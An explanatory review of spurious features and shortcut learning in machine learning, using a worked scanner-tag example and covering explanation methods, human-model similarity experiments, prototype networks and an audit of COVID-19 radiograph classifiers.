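# Spurious features and the limits of explanation methods in high-stakes machine learning

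## What spurious features, similarity and explanations are

A spurious feature is an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. A model that relies on one can score very well and still have learned little of what its makers wanted. Researchers often illustrate the problem with Clever Hans, a horse that the schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out answers with his hoof and appeared to add, read, spell and know the calendar.

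In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing these abilities by showing the horse cards with numerals on them. When the questioner knew the number, Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials. When nobody present knew it, he was right in 8% of 49. Pfungst also tested Hans with large blinders on. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner, and in only two of the 35 in which he certainly could not. Questioners leaned forward a little after asking the question, then jerked their heads up very slightly when the taps reached the right number. Hans was watching for this jerk, which most onlookers never noticed. When Pfungst told Hans to tap 13 but deliberately stayed bent over until he had counted 20, Hans tapped 20.

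That last trial is an early example of a direct test that machine learning researchers run in software. They change a suspected feature in the input, keep the rest fixed, and run the model again.

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the definition of "spurious" used above. Its example is a hospital's tag in the corner of a hand radiograph. The tag has no clinical bearing on the patient's age, but it can indicate age if most of that hospital's images are of children. The pixels alone don't show that the tag is irrelevant, and the paper adds that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately takes domain expertise.

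Shortcut learning occurs when a model relies on a spurious feature because it predicts the training labels well. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses this term for failures that different fields had studied under different names. One example is a network that recognises cows on grass but fails on a cow at the beach. The paper classifies decision rules by where they work. Many rules fit the training images, some of those also work on new images drawn at random from the same source, and fewer keep working when conditions change. A shortcut works on new images from the same source but fails when conditions change, so the usual test on a random portion of the data held back from training cannot catch it.

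A dataset can contain a spurious feature that no model uses. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of text classifiers, formally distinguishes the attributes that correlate spuriously with the labels from those a trained model relies on, which may be only a subset. It treats finding that subset as a separate task from finding the correlations.

### A worked example: the scanner tag

Suppose a hospital collects 1,000 chest images, 500 from sick patients and 500 from healthy ones. The scanner on the ward for serious cases stamps a small tag in the corner of each image, so the tag appears on 475 of the sick patients' images (95%) and 25 of the healthy patients' (5%). Diagnosing by a real sign of disease, a lesion, would be correct for 80% of the patients in each group.

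A rule that predicts "sick" whenever the tag is present classifies 475 sick and 475 healthy patients correctly, for an accuracy of 95%. The lesion rule gets 400 of each right, or 80%, so anyone choosing by accuracy would pick the tag rule. But if half of the images in each group at a second hospital carry the tag, the tag rule is right for only 250 sick and 250 healthy patients, or 50%, while the lesion rule stays at 80%. External validation, which means testing a model on data from a place or period that supplied none of its training data, reveals the tag rule's failure here. An audit of COVID-19 radiograph models found the same kind of drop in accuracy.

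Even a model with access to both features would give the same answers as the tag rule. If the tag and the lesion sign occur independently within each group, the tag is 19 times as common among the sick as among the healthy, and the lesion sign only 4 times as common. A patient with the tag and no lesion sign is then sick with odds of 19 to 4, a probability of about 83%. A patient with the lesion sign and no tag is healthy with the same odds. Since the tag is the better guide whenever the two features disagree, the most accurate rule that anyone could extract from the first hospital's data gives exactly the answers of the tag rule, and training that arrives at those answers has worked as designed.

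D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this a structural failure in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, and cite a real skin-cancer classifier that relied strongly on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things about those patients that the photographs don't show, so the best possible predictor on that data had to use the ink. In deployment, the classifier is supposed to help doctors make that judgement, so there would be no ink yet.

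*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) puts the idea in terms of probability. Split the input $z$ into a core part and a spurious part, and let $y$ be the quantity to predict. The spurious part carries information about $y$ beyond the core part during training, and none during deployment:

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp_{\text{train}} y \mid z_{\text{core}}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp_{\text{deploy}} y \mid z_{\text{core}}$$

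The tag fits the definition of a spurious feature. Among patients at the first hospital who show the lesion sign, the probability of disease is about 99% with the tag and 17% without it. At the second hospital, it is 80% with or without the tag.

The average error also does not show which patients the errors affect. At the first hospital, the tag rule misses all 25 sick patients whose images lack the tag. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) uses a common measure from earlier work on group robustness. The measure groups cases by both label and spurious attribute, then subtracts the average error from the error in the worst group. For the tag rule, the gap is 100% minus 5%, or 95 percentage points. Calculating it requires a record of which images carry a tag, and few people record a feature they do not suspect. *Spurious Tool Use* applies the measure to AI agents, which suggests that the pattern extends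 beyond images. In training, one agent learned to use web search for factual questions and a code interpreter for mathematics, but the factual questions came with a meaningless string of markup. When the same string was appended to a mathematics problem, the agent ran a web search.

### Two kinds of similarity

A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, its internal representation, and computes its answer from that list. Two images with nearly the same list get nearly the same treatment, whatever they show. Researchers often measure the closeness of two such lists, treated as vectors $u$ and $v$, by the cosine of the angle between them:

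$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Model-learned similarity is closeness in this sense. Human-meaningful similarity is how alike people, or experts in a field, judge two cases to be for the purpose at hand.

The scanner example shows how much a model's measure of similarity can differ from a radiologist's. A model that has come to weight the tag heavily might represent each image with only two numbers, its response to the tag and its response to the lesion sign. A sick patient with both features gets (10, 1), a healthy patient whose image carries the tag gets (10, 0), and a second sick patient with the lesion sign but no tag gets (0, 1). The cosine similarity is 0.995 between the first sick patient and the healthy one, but 0.10 between the two sick patients. A radiologist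 would group the two sick patients together. Real representations have hundreds or thousands of unnamed numbers, so nobody can spot such a grouping by looking at them.

Geirhos and colleagues found that neural networks and people often disagree about which images are alike. Networks put images that look almost nothing alike to people into the same category, and can label an abstract pattern "guitar" with high certainty. They also separate images that people treat as the same, such as a photograph and a copy with a little noise added. Geirhos and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the networks generalise widely, but in a direction nobody intended. That seems right, and it makes the problem harder to notice, because a network that had only memorised its training images would fail an ordinary test on held-out images.

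### What the training data cannot settle

At the first hospital, some patients had one feature without the other, so the data included at least a few counterexamples to the tag rule. Suppose instead that every sick patient has both the tag and the lesion sign, and no healthy patient has either. The two rules then agree on every training image and every held-out image from the same source. Their error is identical, and would remain so however many more images were collected from that hospital.

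Geirhos and colleagues built a small example of this by training a network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task: shape, location, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). People go by shape, but the network used location and did no better than guessing once the researchers moved the objects. They stress that no network could have inferred from those pictures that it was supposed to use shape.

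When the data allow more than one solution, the network's design and the details of its training determine which one it learns. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over the image, could not have taken the location shortcut. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) describes a similar case with handwritten digits, where even digits had a white patch at the bottom left and odd digits had one at the bottom right. The patch did not harm the performance of a type of network called Deep Sets, but a plain multilayer network, which is sensitive to position, learned the patch's location and did poorly on test images where the patch was placed at random. The strength of the correlation between the spurious feature and the label also matters. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a two-layer network that has to learn the "exclusive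 or" rule (true when exactly one of two inputs is true) from data that also contain a simpler spurious feature. It proves that under standard training, the spurious feature inevitably comes to dominate when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible. The theorem covers a very small network, so it is only suggestive for large ones.

Chance also affects which shortcuts a model learns. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models with equally good held-out scores, and they show that changing only the random seed can produce models that encode different shortcuts. Two hospitals could train the same design on the same images and get models with equally good test scores, one of which fails when used elsewhere while the other still works.

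Telling the rules apart requires information from outside the training set. This can be a plain fact, such as that scanners, not diseases, print tags. It can also be images that show one feature without the other, either collected at another hospital or made by editing the tag out, but someone must know enough to look for those images.

### Four senses of "spurious"

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when it is not causal. For example, the tidal range and the brightness of the night rise and fall together because the moon drives both, but changing the tide would not change the light. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, point out that a model could still predict tides from brightness fairly well. They surveyed 200 machine learning papers, analysed 65 of them in depth, and found that researchers seldom use the causal definition. Instead,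 researchers call a correlation spurious when it is irrelevant to the task (relevance), when it fails on new data (generalizability), when a person would not use it (human-likeness), or when using it causes harm (harmfulness).

The four often coincide. Bell and Wang discuss a pneumonia model that had learned to detect a metal token, which radiology technicians place at the edge of the image in slightly different positions at different hospitals. The token has nothing to do with lungs, its position doesn't help with diagnosis at a new hospital, no physician would diagnose from it, and a wrong diagnosis could hurt someone.

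In other cases, a correlation can pass one test and fail another. Online abuse targets minority groups, so mentions of those groups correlate with toxic language. This correlation is stable, so it passes the test of generalizability, but it fails the test of harm because a moderation model that uses it will flag innocent posts in which people say they are gay. A résumé screener that closely copies human recruiters is human-like, but it may also copy their prejudices. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 95% of the images of blond people show women, and models trained to recognise hair colour tend to use gender as well. Researchers call this use of gender spurious because gender is a protected attribute, although Bell and Wang think it is unlikely to do much harm.

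Each sense also has its own weakness. No correlation holds in every conceivable dataset, so generalizability means little unless one specifies which datasets count, such as those from particular hospitals or years. Relevance depends on how one states the task. In a photograph of an angler holding up a tench, the angler is irrelevant only because the permitted labels include "tench" and not "angler". *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) observes that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature, with some researchers defining it by failure to generalize and others by the lack of a causal link, and proposes to require both.

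Adebayo and colleagues' definition is based on relevance. This is probably the most workable choice for a diagnostic model, because a clinician can apply it before the model has failed or hurt anybody, but clinicians can be wrong about what is relevant.

### Bad labels and unseen signals

A badly chosen label can look like a spurious feature, but it needs a different remedy. Amazon trained a hiring tool on past human decisions, and the tool came to prefer men. Geirhos and colleagues list it among shortcut failures and note that deleting applicants' names would not have helped, since the model could infer gender from the names of women's colleges. But if the label means "the sort of person we used to hire", gender may be a good predictor of it, and will remain one on next year's data from the same recruiters. The label is then at fault, and removing features one at a time won't fix it. The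 company needs a label that stands for doing the job well. In the scanner tag example, the label is sound (the patients really are sick) and the feature is at fault.

The other is a valid signal that people do not perceive. Networks pick up high-frequency patterns in images, which are fine variations almost invisible to the eye, and Geirhos and colleagues count these among the subtler shortcuts. But a disease might also alter the texture of tissue too finely for a radiologist to see, and a scanner might leave noise that is just as fine. A model could predict well from either, though only the noise is spurious. The human-likeness sense would classify both as spurious, which would exclude a useful signal in medicine, where one reason for building a model is to do better than people. External validation on different scanners helps to separate the two, as does a biological account of why the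 texture should change. Neither is conclusive alone. For example, a flaw that many scanners share will appear at other hospitals too.

### How explanation methods work

If a model might be using the tag, an obvious step is to seek an explanation of its output. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes transparent models, which are simple enough to serve as their own explanation, from post hoc methods, which are applied to a finished model. A post hoc explanation may be local, covering one prediction, or global, covering the model's overall behaviour. Four families of explanation methods matter for spurious features.

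Feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its part in the output. A simple version computes the gradient, which is how much the model's score for "sick" would change if each pixel in turn became very slightly brighter. Other versions average the gradient over noisy copies of the image or add it up along a path from a blank image to the real one. A saliency map shows these scores drawn over the image. For the tag rule, the map should ideally show a bright patch in the corner. The map can show where the model is sensitive, but the viewer has to work out what in that region matters.

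Concept-based explanation measures how much a model's output depends on a concept the user has named. In the best-known method, TCAV, the user collects images that contain the concept, say "hospital tag", and others that do not. The method finds the direction in the model's internal representation that separates the two sets, then counts the images of sick patients for which a small step in that direction would raise the score for "sick". The result is in terms a doctor can use, but the user has to think of the tag before the method can test for it.

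Example-based explanation shows training cases, or parts of images, that the model treats as similar to the present case or that influenced its output. The simplest form retrieves the nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. Influence functions instead estimate how much each training case affected the error on the present one, and rank the cases accordingly. A doctor who asks about the healthy patient with the tag would see sick patients with tags, but she might not notice the tags. Bove and colleagues observe that users have their own idea of which cases are alike, which may differ from the system's.

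A counterfactual image is a version of the input altered, usually by a generative model, so that the classifier changes its answer. If the tag disappears from the corner and the answer flips from "sick" to "healthy", the viewer has a strong hint that the classifier relies on the tag. In a direct test, such as the matched comparisons that D'Amour and colleagues call contrastive evaluations, a researcher chooses to change the tag and leaves everything else alone. The changes in a counterfactual image come instead from the generative model, which may remove the tag, shrink the heart and lighten the lungs all at once, so the viewer can't tell which change flipped the answer.

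### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it identifies what the model actually depends on, and plausible to the degree that it matches what a person expects to see. If a model relies on the scanner tag, a saliency map that highlights the tag is faithful but looks wrong to a radiologist, while a map that highlights the lungs is plausible but unfaithful. A human-aligned explanation, one that agrees with human judgements about which features matter, is plausible by definition but may not be faithful.

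Bove and colleagues argue that faithfulness should be assessed before anything else about an explanation, because an unfaithful explanation can lead people to reject a sound system or trust an unsound one. They also concede that faithfulness is still hard to define precisely. They treat methods that follow an explicit formula, such as gradient methods, as faithful by design, which seems too generous. Even a correctly computed gradient may not show what the user wants to know, which is whether the model would have predicted "sick" without the tag. Mathematical proofs about attribution address this gap.

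A radiologist can judge a saliency map's plausibility just by looking at it, but testing its faithfulness requires taking the tag out of the image and running the model again.

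## Experiments comparing what models and people judge similar

The scanner example used invented numbers to show how a model might group patients by a tag when a radiologist would group them by disease. To measure such disagreements on real images, researchers often use the odd-one-out task from psychology. A person sees three images and picks the one that fits least well with the other two. The remaining two are the pair the person finds most alike. The task avoids numerical ratings of similarity because different people would use the scale differently.

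A network cannot do the task directly, so researchers infer its choice from its internal representations. In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) ran the three images through a network, computed the cosine similarity between each pair of representations, and treated the image outside the most similar pair as the network's odd one out. Odd-one-out accuracy is the percentage of triplets for which the network's choice matches the person's.

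### A triplet with three cosines

The three patients from the scanner example make a triplet, with the representations (10, 1) for the sick patient with a tag, (10, 0) for the healthy patient and (0, 1) for the sick patient without a tag.

| Pair | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Sick with tag, healthy with tag | 0.995 |
| Sick with tag, sick without tag | 0.100 |
| Healthy with tag, sick without tag | 0 |

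The two tagged images are the closest pair for the model, so its odd one out is the sick patient without a tag. A radiologist would pick the healthy patient, so the triplet would lower the model's measured agreement with people.

Random guessing would match a person's answer 33.3% of the time. No model can score 100% because people disagree. Suppose 25 people are shown a knife, a table and a candelabra, and 15 pick the knife, seven the table and three the candelabra. The best possible answer, the knife, then matches only 60% of them.

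Much of the human data comes from THINGS, a collection of photographs covering 1,854 kinds of object, including animals, food and tools. Muttenthaler and colleagues used a set of 1.46 million answers from 5,301 crowdworkers. The researchers who gathered those answers asked 25 people about each of 1,000 triplets, and estimated from the disagreements that no method could score above 67.22%.

### What raised the scores

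Muttenthaler and colleagues tested dozens of networks, all from 2022 or earlier. Networks that were better at recognising objects were hardly better at matching people's odd-one-out choices. AlexNet, an early network, correctly classifies 56.52% of the test photographs in ImageNet, a standard labelled collection, and its odd-one-out accuracy was 50.47%. NASNet-L, a later network, classifies 80.77% correctly, and its odd-one-out accuracy was 51.68%. Across all the networks, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and odd-one-out accuracy was only 0.099.

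The triplet format does not explain this weak correlation. As a control, Muttenthaler and colleagues used the category labels of another image collection to build triplets with two images from one broad category and one from another. On these triplets, the correlation with ImageNet accuracy was 0.70. Networks that classify better are also better at grouping images by labelled category, but people's similarity judgements in THINGS depend on more than those categories.

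The number of parameters and the architecture also made no difference, but the training objective (the quantity minimised during training) made a large one. Two versions of ResNet-50 differed by less than a quarter of a percentage point in ImageNet accuracy. The version trained to score classes by cosine similarity reached an odd-one-out accuracy of 52.82%, while the version trained on slightly softened labels reached 45.78%.

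Networks that learn without labels showed a similar split. SimCLR and MoCo-v2 learn to make the representations of two altered copies of one image similar and to push those of different images apart. They scored 47.28% and 47.85%. Barlow Twins and SwAV, which do not contrast different images in this way, scored 42.44% and 42.27%, although both classify ImageNet photographs more accurately than SimCLR and MoCo-v2.

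Training data also mattered. A very large vision transformer trained on about three billion labelled images had one of the highest scores, 53.94%, which is about 61% of the way from chance to the ceiling. A smaller transformer trained on ImageNet scored 37.03%, and comparisons within families of networks suggest that the difference came from the data rather than size. Networks trained on images with captions did less well at first. One of them, a version of CLIP, scored 46.71%, below AlexNet.

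The advantage of the captioned data appeared after Muttenthaler and colleagues used some of the human answers to learn a linear transformation of each network's representation, which they tested on objects not used to learn it. Such a transformation can stretch, shrink or mix the numbers in a representation, but cannot add information. In the scanner triplet, shrinking the response to the tag a hundredfold would change the representations to (0.1, 1), (0.1, 0) and (0, 1). The cosine for the two sick patients would rise to 0.995 and the cosine for the two tagged images would fall to 0.10, making the healthy patient the odd one out, as the radiologist would judge.

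On THINGS, the transformation raised agreement with human judgements to between 60% and 61.5% for the captioned-image networks and the very large transformer, roughly 80% of the way from chance to the ceiling. It also improved agreement with two other sets of human judgements, made by arranging images on a screen by similarity. These networks had therefore kept most of the information behind human judgements of everyday objects but weighted it differently. AlexNet rose only to 53.84%, so reweighting was not enough for that network.

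Networks captured similarities among animals and foods fairly well, but did less well with sports equipment or royal objects. Results differed little across captioned datasets ranging from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so Muttenthaler and colleagues suspected that more data alone would not close the remaining gap with human judgments.

### Same choices for different reasons

Odd-one-out accuracy measures how often a model and people choose the same object, but not why they choose it. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) looked for the properties of objects that best predict the choices. They used 4.7 million human judgements of the 1,854 THINGS objects and, for comparison, 20 million choices derived from VGG-16, an older image classifier that vision scientists often compare with people.

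The procedure fitted a list of dimensions, such as "food" or "round", to each set of choices. Every object gets a weight of zero or more on each dimension, and most weights are at or near zero. Two objects count as similar when they have high weights on the same dimensions. The procedure found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network.

Two raters who did not know which dimensions came from which source then sorted them into semantic ones (what a thing is or what it is for), visual ones (what it looks like), mixtures and unclear cases. Semantic dimensions dominated in people. Visual and mixed dimensions were much more important in VGG-16, and four other networks had the same bias. CLIP had a smaller bias, which fits the earlier finding that captions help.

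Overall, VGG-16's similarity values correlated moderately with people's, at 0.55, though some individual dimensions matched much more closely, at up to 0.80. Mahner and colleagues looked at the images on which a matching pair of dimensions differed most, and found that dimensions with the same label could still differ considerably. The human "animal" dimension had high weights for animals throughout, while the network's had very low weights for some animals and high weights for things such as cages and mesh. The network could have learned this association from photographs of caged animals, which would make it a plausible starting point for a shortcut. The study did not test whether the network relies on cages when it labels images as animals.

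Common explanation methods had not exposed the problem. Before comparing the dimensions with human ones, Mahner and colleagues had drawn saliency maps for them, generated images that maximised their values, and edited the colour, shape and background of photographs to see which dimensions changed. The results all seemed to fit the names people had given the dimensions. But a map that highlights the dog in a photograph of a dog cannot show whether the dimension responds only to animals or also to cages, which would require testing it on a picture of an empty cage.

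They also removed each dimension in turn and recorded how much the predicted choice changed. In a sizeable fraction of cases, the person and the network had made the same choice using different dimensions. For example, a person might pair a lemon with a banana because both are fruit, while a network pairs them because both are yellow. The difference would show only on another triplet, such as a lemon, a lime and a yellow tennis ball. A network could therefore reach the ceiling on one set of triplets while using different features from people.

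### Inputs that a network treats as the same

Odd-one-out experiments use ordinary photographs. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) instead searched among all possible images for ones that a network cannot distinguish from a given photograph. They called these images model metamers, after the term for physically different stimuli, such as two mixtures of light, that look identical to people.

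To make one, they chose a layer of the network and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes, for a photograph $x$. They then began with an image of random noise, $x'$, and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to bring its activations at that layer closer to the photograph's, without changing the network itself. If $f_\ell$ gives the activations at layer $\ell$, the procedure looks for the image that minimises

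$$\frac{\lVert f_\ell(x') - f_\ell(x) \rVert}{\lVert f_\ell(x) \rVert}$$

Each later layer computes its activations from the earlier ones, so a close match at the chosen layer also produces a close match in the network's final output. Feather and colleagues kept an image only if its activations matched the original's far better than the activations of two randomly chosen photographs match each other, and if the network gave it the same label as the original.

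If a layer of the scanner model keeps only its responses to the tag and the lesion sign, and a patient's radiograph is represented there as (10, 1), then any other image that produces those two numbers is a metamer of the radiograph. It could be grey static with a tag in the corner and a suitable speck in the middle. The model would classify it as "sick" with the same confidence as the real radiograph.

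People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. Metamers from early layers resembled the original photographs, and people could usually say what they showed. Recognition fell in later layers and was close to chance at the deepest, although the networks still labelled the images correctly. Many of these deepest-layer metamers looked like noise, and people's errors on them had no detectable pattern. All ten image networks in this part of the study showed the decline, as did two speech networks when listeners had to identify a word from 793 options.

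The test was lenient because people only had to name the metamer's category, even if they could tell it apart from the photograph. By the late layers, the networks had discarded so much of the information people use that even this was nearly impossible. The remaining information was still enough for the networks to produce the right label, as the scanner tag is. However, a metamer made from noise is unlikely to appear in a hospital, and its existence does not prove that the network errs on real images.

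Feather and colleagues also tried to make the metamers more recognisable by changing how the networks were built and trained. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* that adversarial training helped the most. This means training on images that an algorithm has altered slightly to cause errors, so that the network has to stop relying on patterns such changes can easily disrupt. Late-layer metamers became easier to recognise, but people still found them much harder to recognise than natural images. Xu and colleagues generated metamers for networks that process graphs, such as webs of linked documents, and found that graphs with very different contents could also produce matching activations.

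Other networks also had trouble recognising these images, which hints at the cause. When people could recognise one network's metamers, other networks tended to recognise them too. Feather and colleagues infer that each network is insensitive to its own set of image changes, beyond those the task requires it to ignore. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by optimising a single image for several networks in turn. Late-layer metamers were recognisable when optimised for a group of convolutional networks, but not when optimised for one network or for a group of standard vision transformers. Lukas and colleagues used other classifiers to score recognisability, so their evidence about human perception is indirect. Still, such differences between networks would be expected if, as D'Amour and colleagues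 argue, a training procedure can return many equally accurate models that rely on different features.

Networks can also distinguish images that look the same to people. In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2025) altered a real image along directions taken from a network's features, using each participant's responses to find where the alteration became visible. Participants were less sensitive to changes based on features from the network's early layers than from its late layers. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network's early processing matches human vision less well than its late processing. This seems to contradict the metamer results.

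However, the two experiments detect different errors. Late-layer metamers reveal differences that people see and the network discards, whereas the MAME procedure can reveal differences that the network registers and people miss, possibly including the fine noise left by a particular scanner. Kamao and colleagues explored only three directions at each of three layers in one adversarially trained network, so their result may not hold for others.

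### Similarity that changes with context

Odd-one-out accuracy and the metamer test both treat a network's representation of an image as fixed, but people's judgements of similarity change with context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model with a fixed measure of similarity picks the dog as the odd one out, because the other two are vehicles. When a picture of a deer is given as context, people pick the canoe, because the horse-drawn cart now counts as a picture of an animal.

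A fixed measure gives each pair of images a single value, so the closest pair in a triplet is always the same. If people's choice changes when the context does, the measure must be wrong in at least one of the contexts, however well anyone has tuned it. Born and colleagues therefore let the context image $c$ alter the comparison between images $i$ and $j$:

$$s_{ij \mid c} = x_i^{\top} A_c \, x_j$$

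Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the two representations, scaled to length 1, and $A_c$ is a matrix that a small network computes from the context image. When $A_c$ is the identity matrix, the formula gives the ordinary cosine similarity.

Suppose that each representation has one number for "animal" and one for "vehicle". The dog is (1, 0), the canoe is (0, 1) and the cart is (0.71, 0.71). The cart is equally similar to the dog and the canoe, with a cosine of 0.71 for each. If having a deer as context doubles the weight of the "animal" number, the similarity of cart and dog rises to 1.42 while that of cart and canoe stays at 0.71, so the canoe becomes the odd one out. A lorry as context might instead double the weight of the "vehicle" number, which would make the dog the odd one out.

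This method improved odd-one-out accuracy by up to 15% over a version without context. It helped all six networks in the study, including three already fine-tuned on human similarity judgements. However, the size of the gain is hard to interpret because of how the triplets were made. The original participants saw one image surrounded by eight others and chose the two most like the central one. Born and colleagues turned each trial into triplets, each containing the two chosen images and one unchosen image, with the central image as context. The "odd one out" is therefore the image that the participant found less like the context image than the other two, so context was bound to matter.

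In other experiments, human judgements changed less with context. Mahner and colleagues asked some people to focus on the main object in each photograph and others to consider the whole image, and found no reliable difference in their odd-one-out choices. Context therefore seems to affect similarity judgements only in some cases. In medicine, the purpose of the comparison probably matters a great deal. Two chest images may be alike to a doctor looking for pneumonia but quite different to one checking the position of a feeding tube, so a single list of nearest neighbours cannot suit both doctors.

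### Agreement and spurious features

A network can score low on the odd-one-out task without relying on a spurious feature. Pairing a lemon with a tennis ball by colour would count as an error because most people would answer differently, but colour is a sensible feature for a fruit-sorting model to use. Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task, and the THINGS participants judged general similarity with no particular task in mind.

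The similarity judgements in THINGS also came from members of the public looking at everyday objects. A dermatologist might see an important difference between two moles that most people would call identical. A skin-cancer model that correctly separated them would score lower against lay judgements. Scores on THINGS therefore cannot show how far a medical model's similarities differ from a specialist's. Measuring that would require specialists to judge triplets of medical images with a stated purpose.

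A high score can be misleading too. Suppose all three images in a triplet come from the ward that tags everything. Two sick patients have the representation (10, 1) and a healthy one has (10, 0). The cosine is 1 for the two sick patients and 0.995 for either of them with the healthy one, so the model and the radiologist both pick the healthy patient as the odd one out. The model would agree with the radiologist every time if it were tested only on that ward's images. The tag affects the result only when some images have it and others don't. Someone who already suspects the tag could build triplets in which the tag and the lesion sign lead to different answers.

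### "This looks like that"

Example-based explanations show users what a model treats as similar. Prototype networks use these similarities to make the prediction itself. The best-known design, ProtoPNet, learns a set of prototypes for each class and ties each one to a patch of a training image. It compares each prototype with every part of a new image, scores the closest match, and adds up the weighted scores to reach a prediction. The user sees a patch of the new image beside a patch of a training image, and the explanation presents the two as looking alike.

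The scores determine the prediction, so the display accurately shows which patches the network matched, but it doesn't show why they matched. Two pictures of a bird's wing could be close in the network's representation because of their colour, their texture, the angle of the feathers or the blur of the camera. The viewer sees two wings and supplies her own reason for the match, which may differ from the network's. Mahner and colleagues found with odd-one-out choices that a person and a network can agree on a pair for different reasons.

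In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) tested whether ProtoPNet's matches would survive image changes that don't matter to a human viewer. By adding faint, specially designed noise to a photograph of a bird, they could make the network match a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's belly. Such noise has to be added deliberately, but ordinary JPEG compression, which shrinks image files and leaves slight traces in the pixels, could also disturb the matches. If one hospital compresses its images more than another, a network could match patches by their compression while the radiologist sees two similar patches of lung.

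The HIVE study (2022), led by Sunnie Kim, tested how people interpret explanations from ProtoPNet and a related design called ProtoTree. Participants rated how alike the matched patches looked, and their ratings often differed from the network's similarity scores. They also tended to find the explanations convincing even when the prediction was wrong, and had difficulty using them to tell right predictions from wrong ones. The prototype tests used bird photographs and lay participants. A specialist looking at familiar images might do better, but would still have to guess which property of the two patches the network had matched.

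## Audits of medical image models

Researchers audit a model to find which features produce its good test scores. The best-documented case comes from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when laboratory tests were scarce and many groups published neural networks that seemed to detect the disease in chest radiographs. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way and investigated what the networks had learned.

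### The COVID-19 models

The published networks had typically learned from positive images from one source and negative images from another. DeGrave and colleagues copied this arrangement, using 408 positive radiographs from an online collection that drew on figures in scientific papers and other web sources. The negatives came from a set of 112,120 radiographs from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of lettering or the way patients stand, predicts the label perfectly, as in the earlier example where every sick patient has the tag and no healthy patient does.

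They also assembled a second dataset that looked safer because its positives and negatives both came from the Valencia region of Spain and the same research team had published both. But the negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the images dated from different periods.

The main network was DenseNet-121, a standard design that several of the published models used. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team made small changes to a representative model and audited hundreds of versions, because the same training procedure can produce different results by chance.

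Medical studies usually report AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. When DeGrave and colleagues tested the networks from the first dataset on the Spanish images, the networks lost half of their predictive performance. This presumably means half of the margin above 0.5, so a model with an AUROC of 0.98 would drop to about 0.74. Although the Spanish cases all came from one region, networks trained on those images also did well on new images from their own sources and badly on the other dataset.

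A drop like this can have other causes. Large networks might pick up more accidental patterns than small ones, but the gap was no smaller in two simpler models. The two datasets might also define the disease differently. An image in a scientific paper probably shows visible signs of COVID-19, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. DeGrave and colleagues therefore relabelled the Spanish images, counting as positive only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, but the gap remained.

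### From saliency maps to a direct test

To find out which features the networks used, DeGrave and colleagues drew saliency maps with a method called Expected Gradients. It gives pixel $i$ of a radiograph $x$ the score

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x_i')\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Here $x'$ is a COVID-negative image drawn from the training data $D$, and $\alpha$ sets how far to blend it towards $x$. For each blend, the method measures how sensitive the model's output $f$ is to the pixel, multiplies this by the difference between the two images at that pixel, and averages the results over many blends. A pixel scores highly if it differs from the same pixel in typical negative images and the output depends on that difference.

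The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted arrows added to images for publication and laterality markers, the letters or tokens that identify the patient's left or right side. In one positive radiograph, the strongest highlights were in the bottom corners, outside the lungs. In another, the only highlighted region was the diaphragm. Arrows are irrelevant to the diagnosis, but the relevance of the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, which the maps also highlighted, is harder to judge. Radiologists do not routinely assess them for COVID-19, and their appearance changes with the patient's position and the direction of the X-ray beam. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that the networks were probably responding to those differences.

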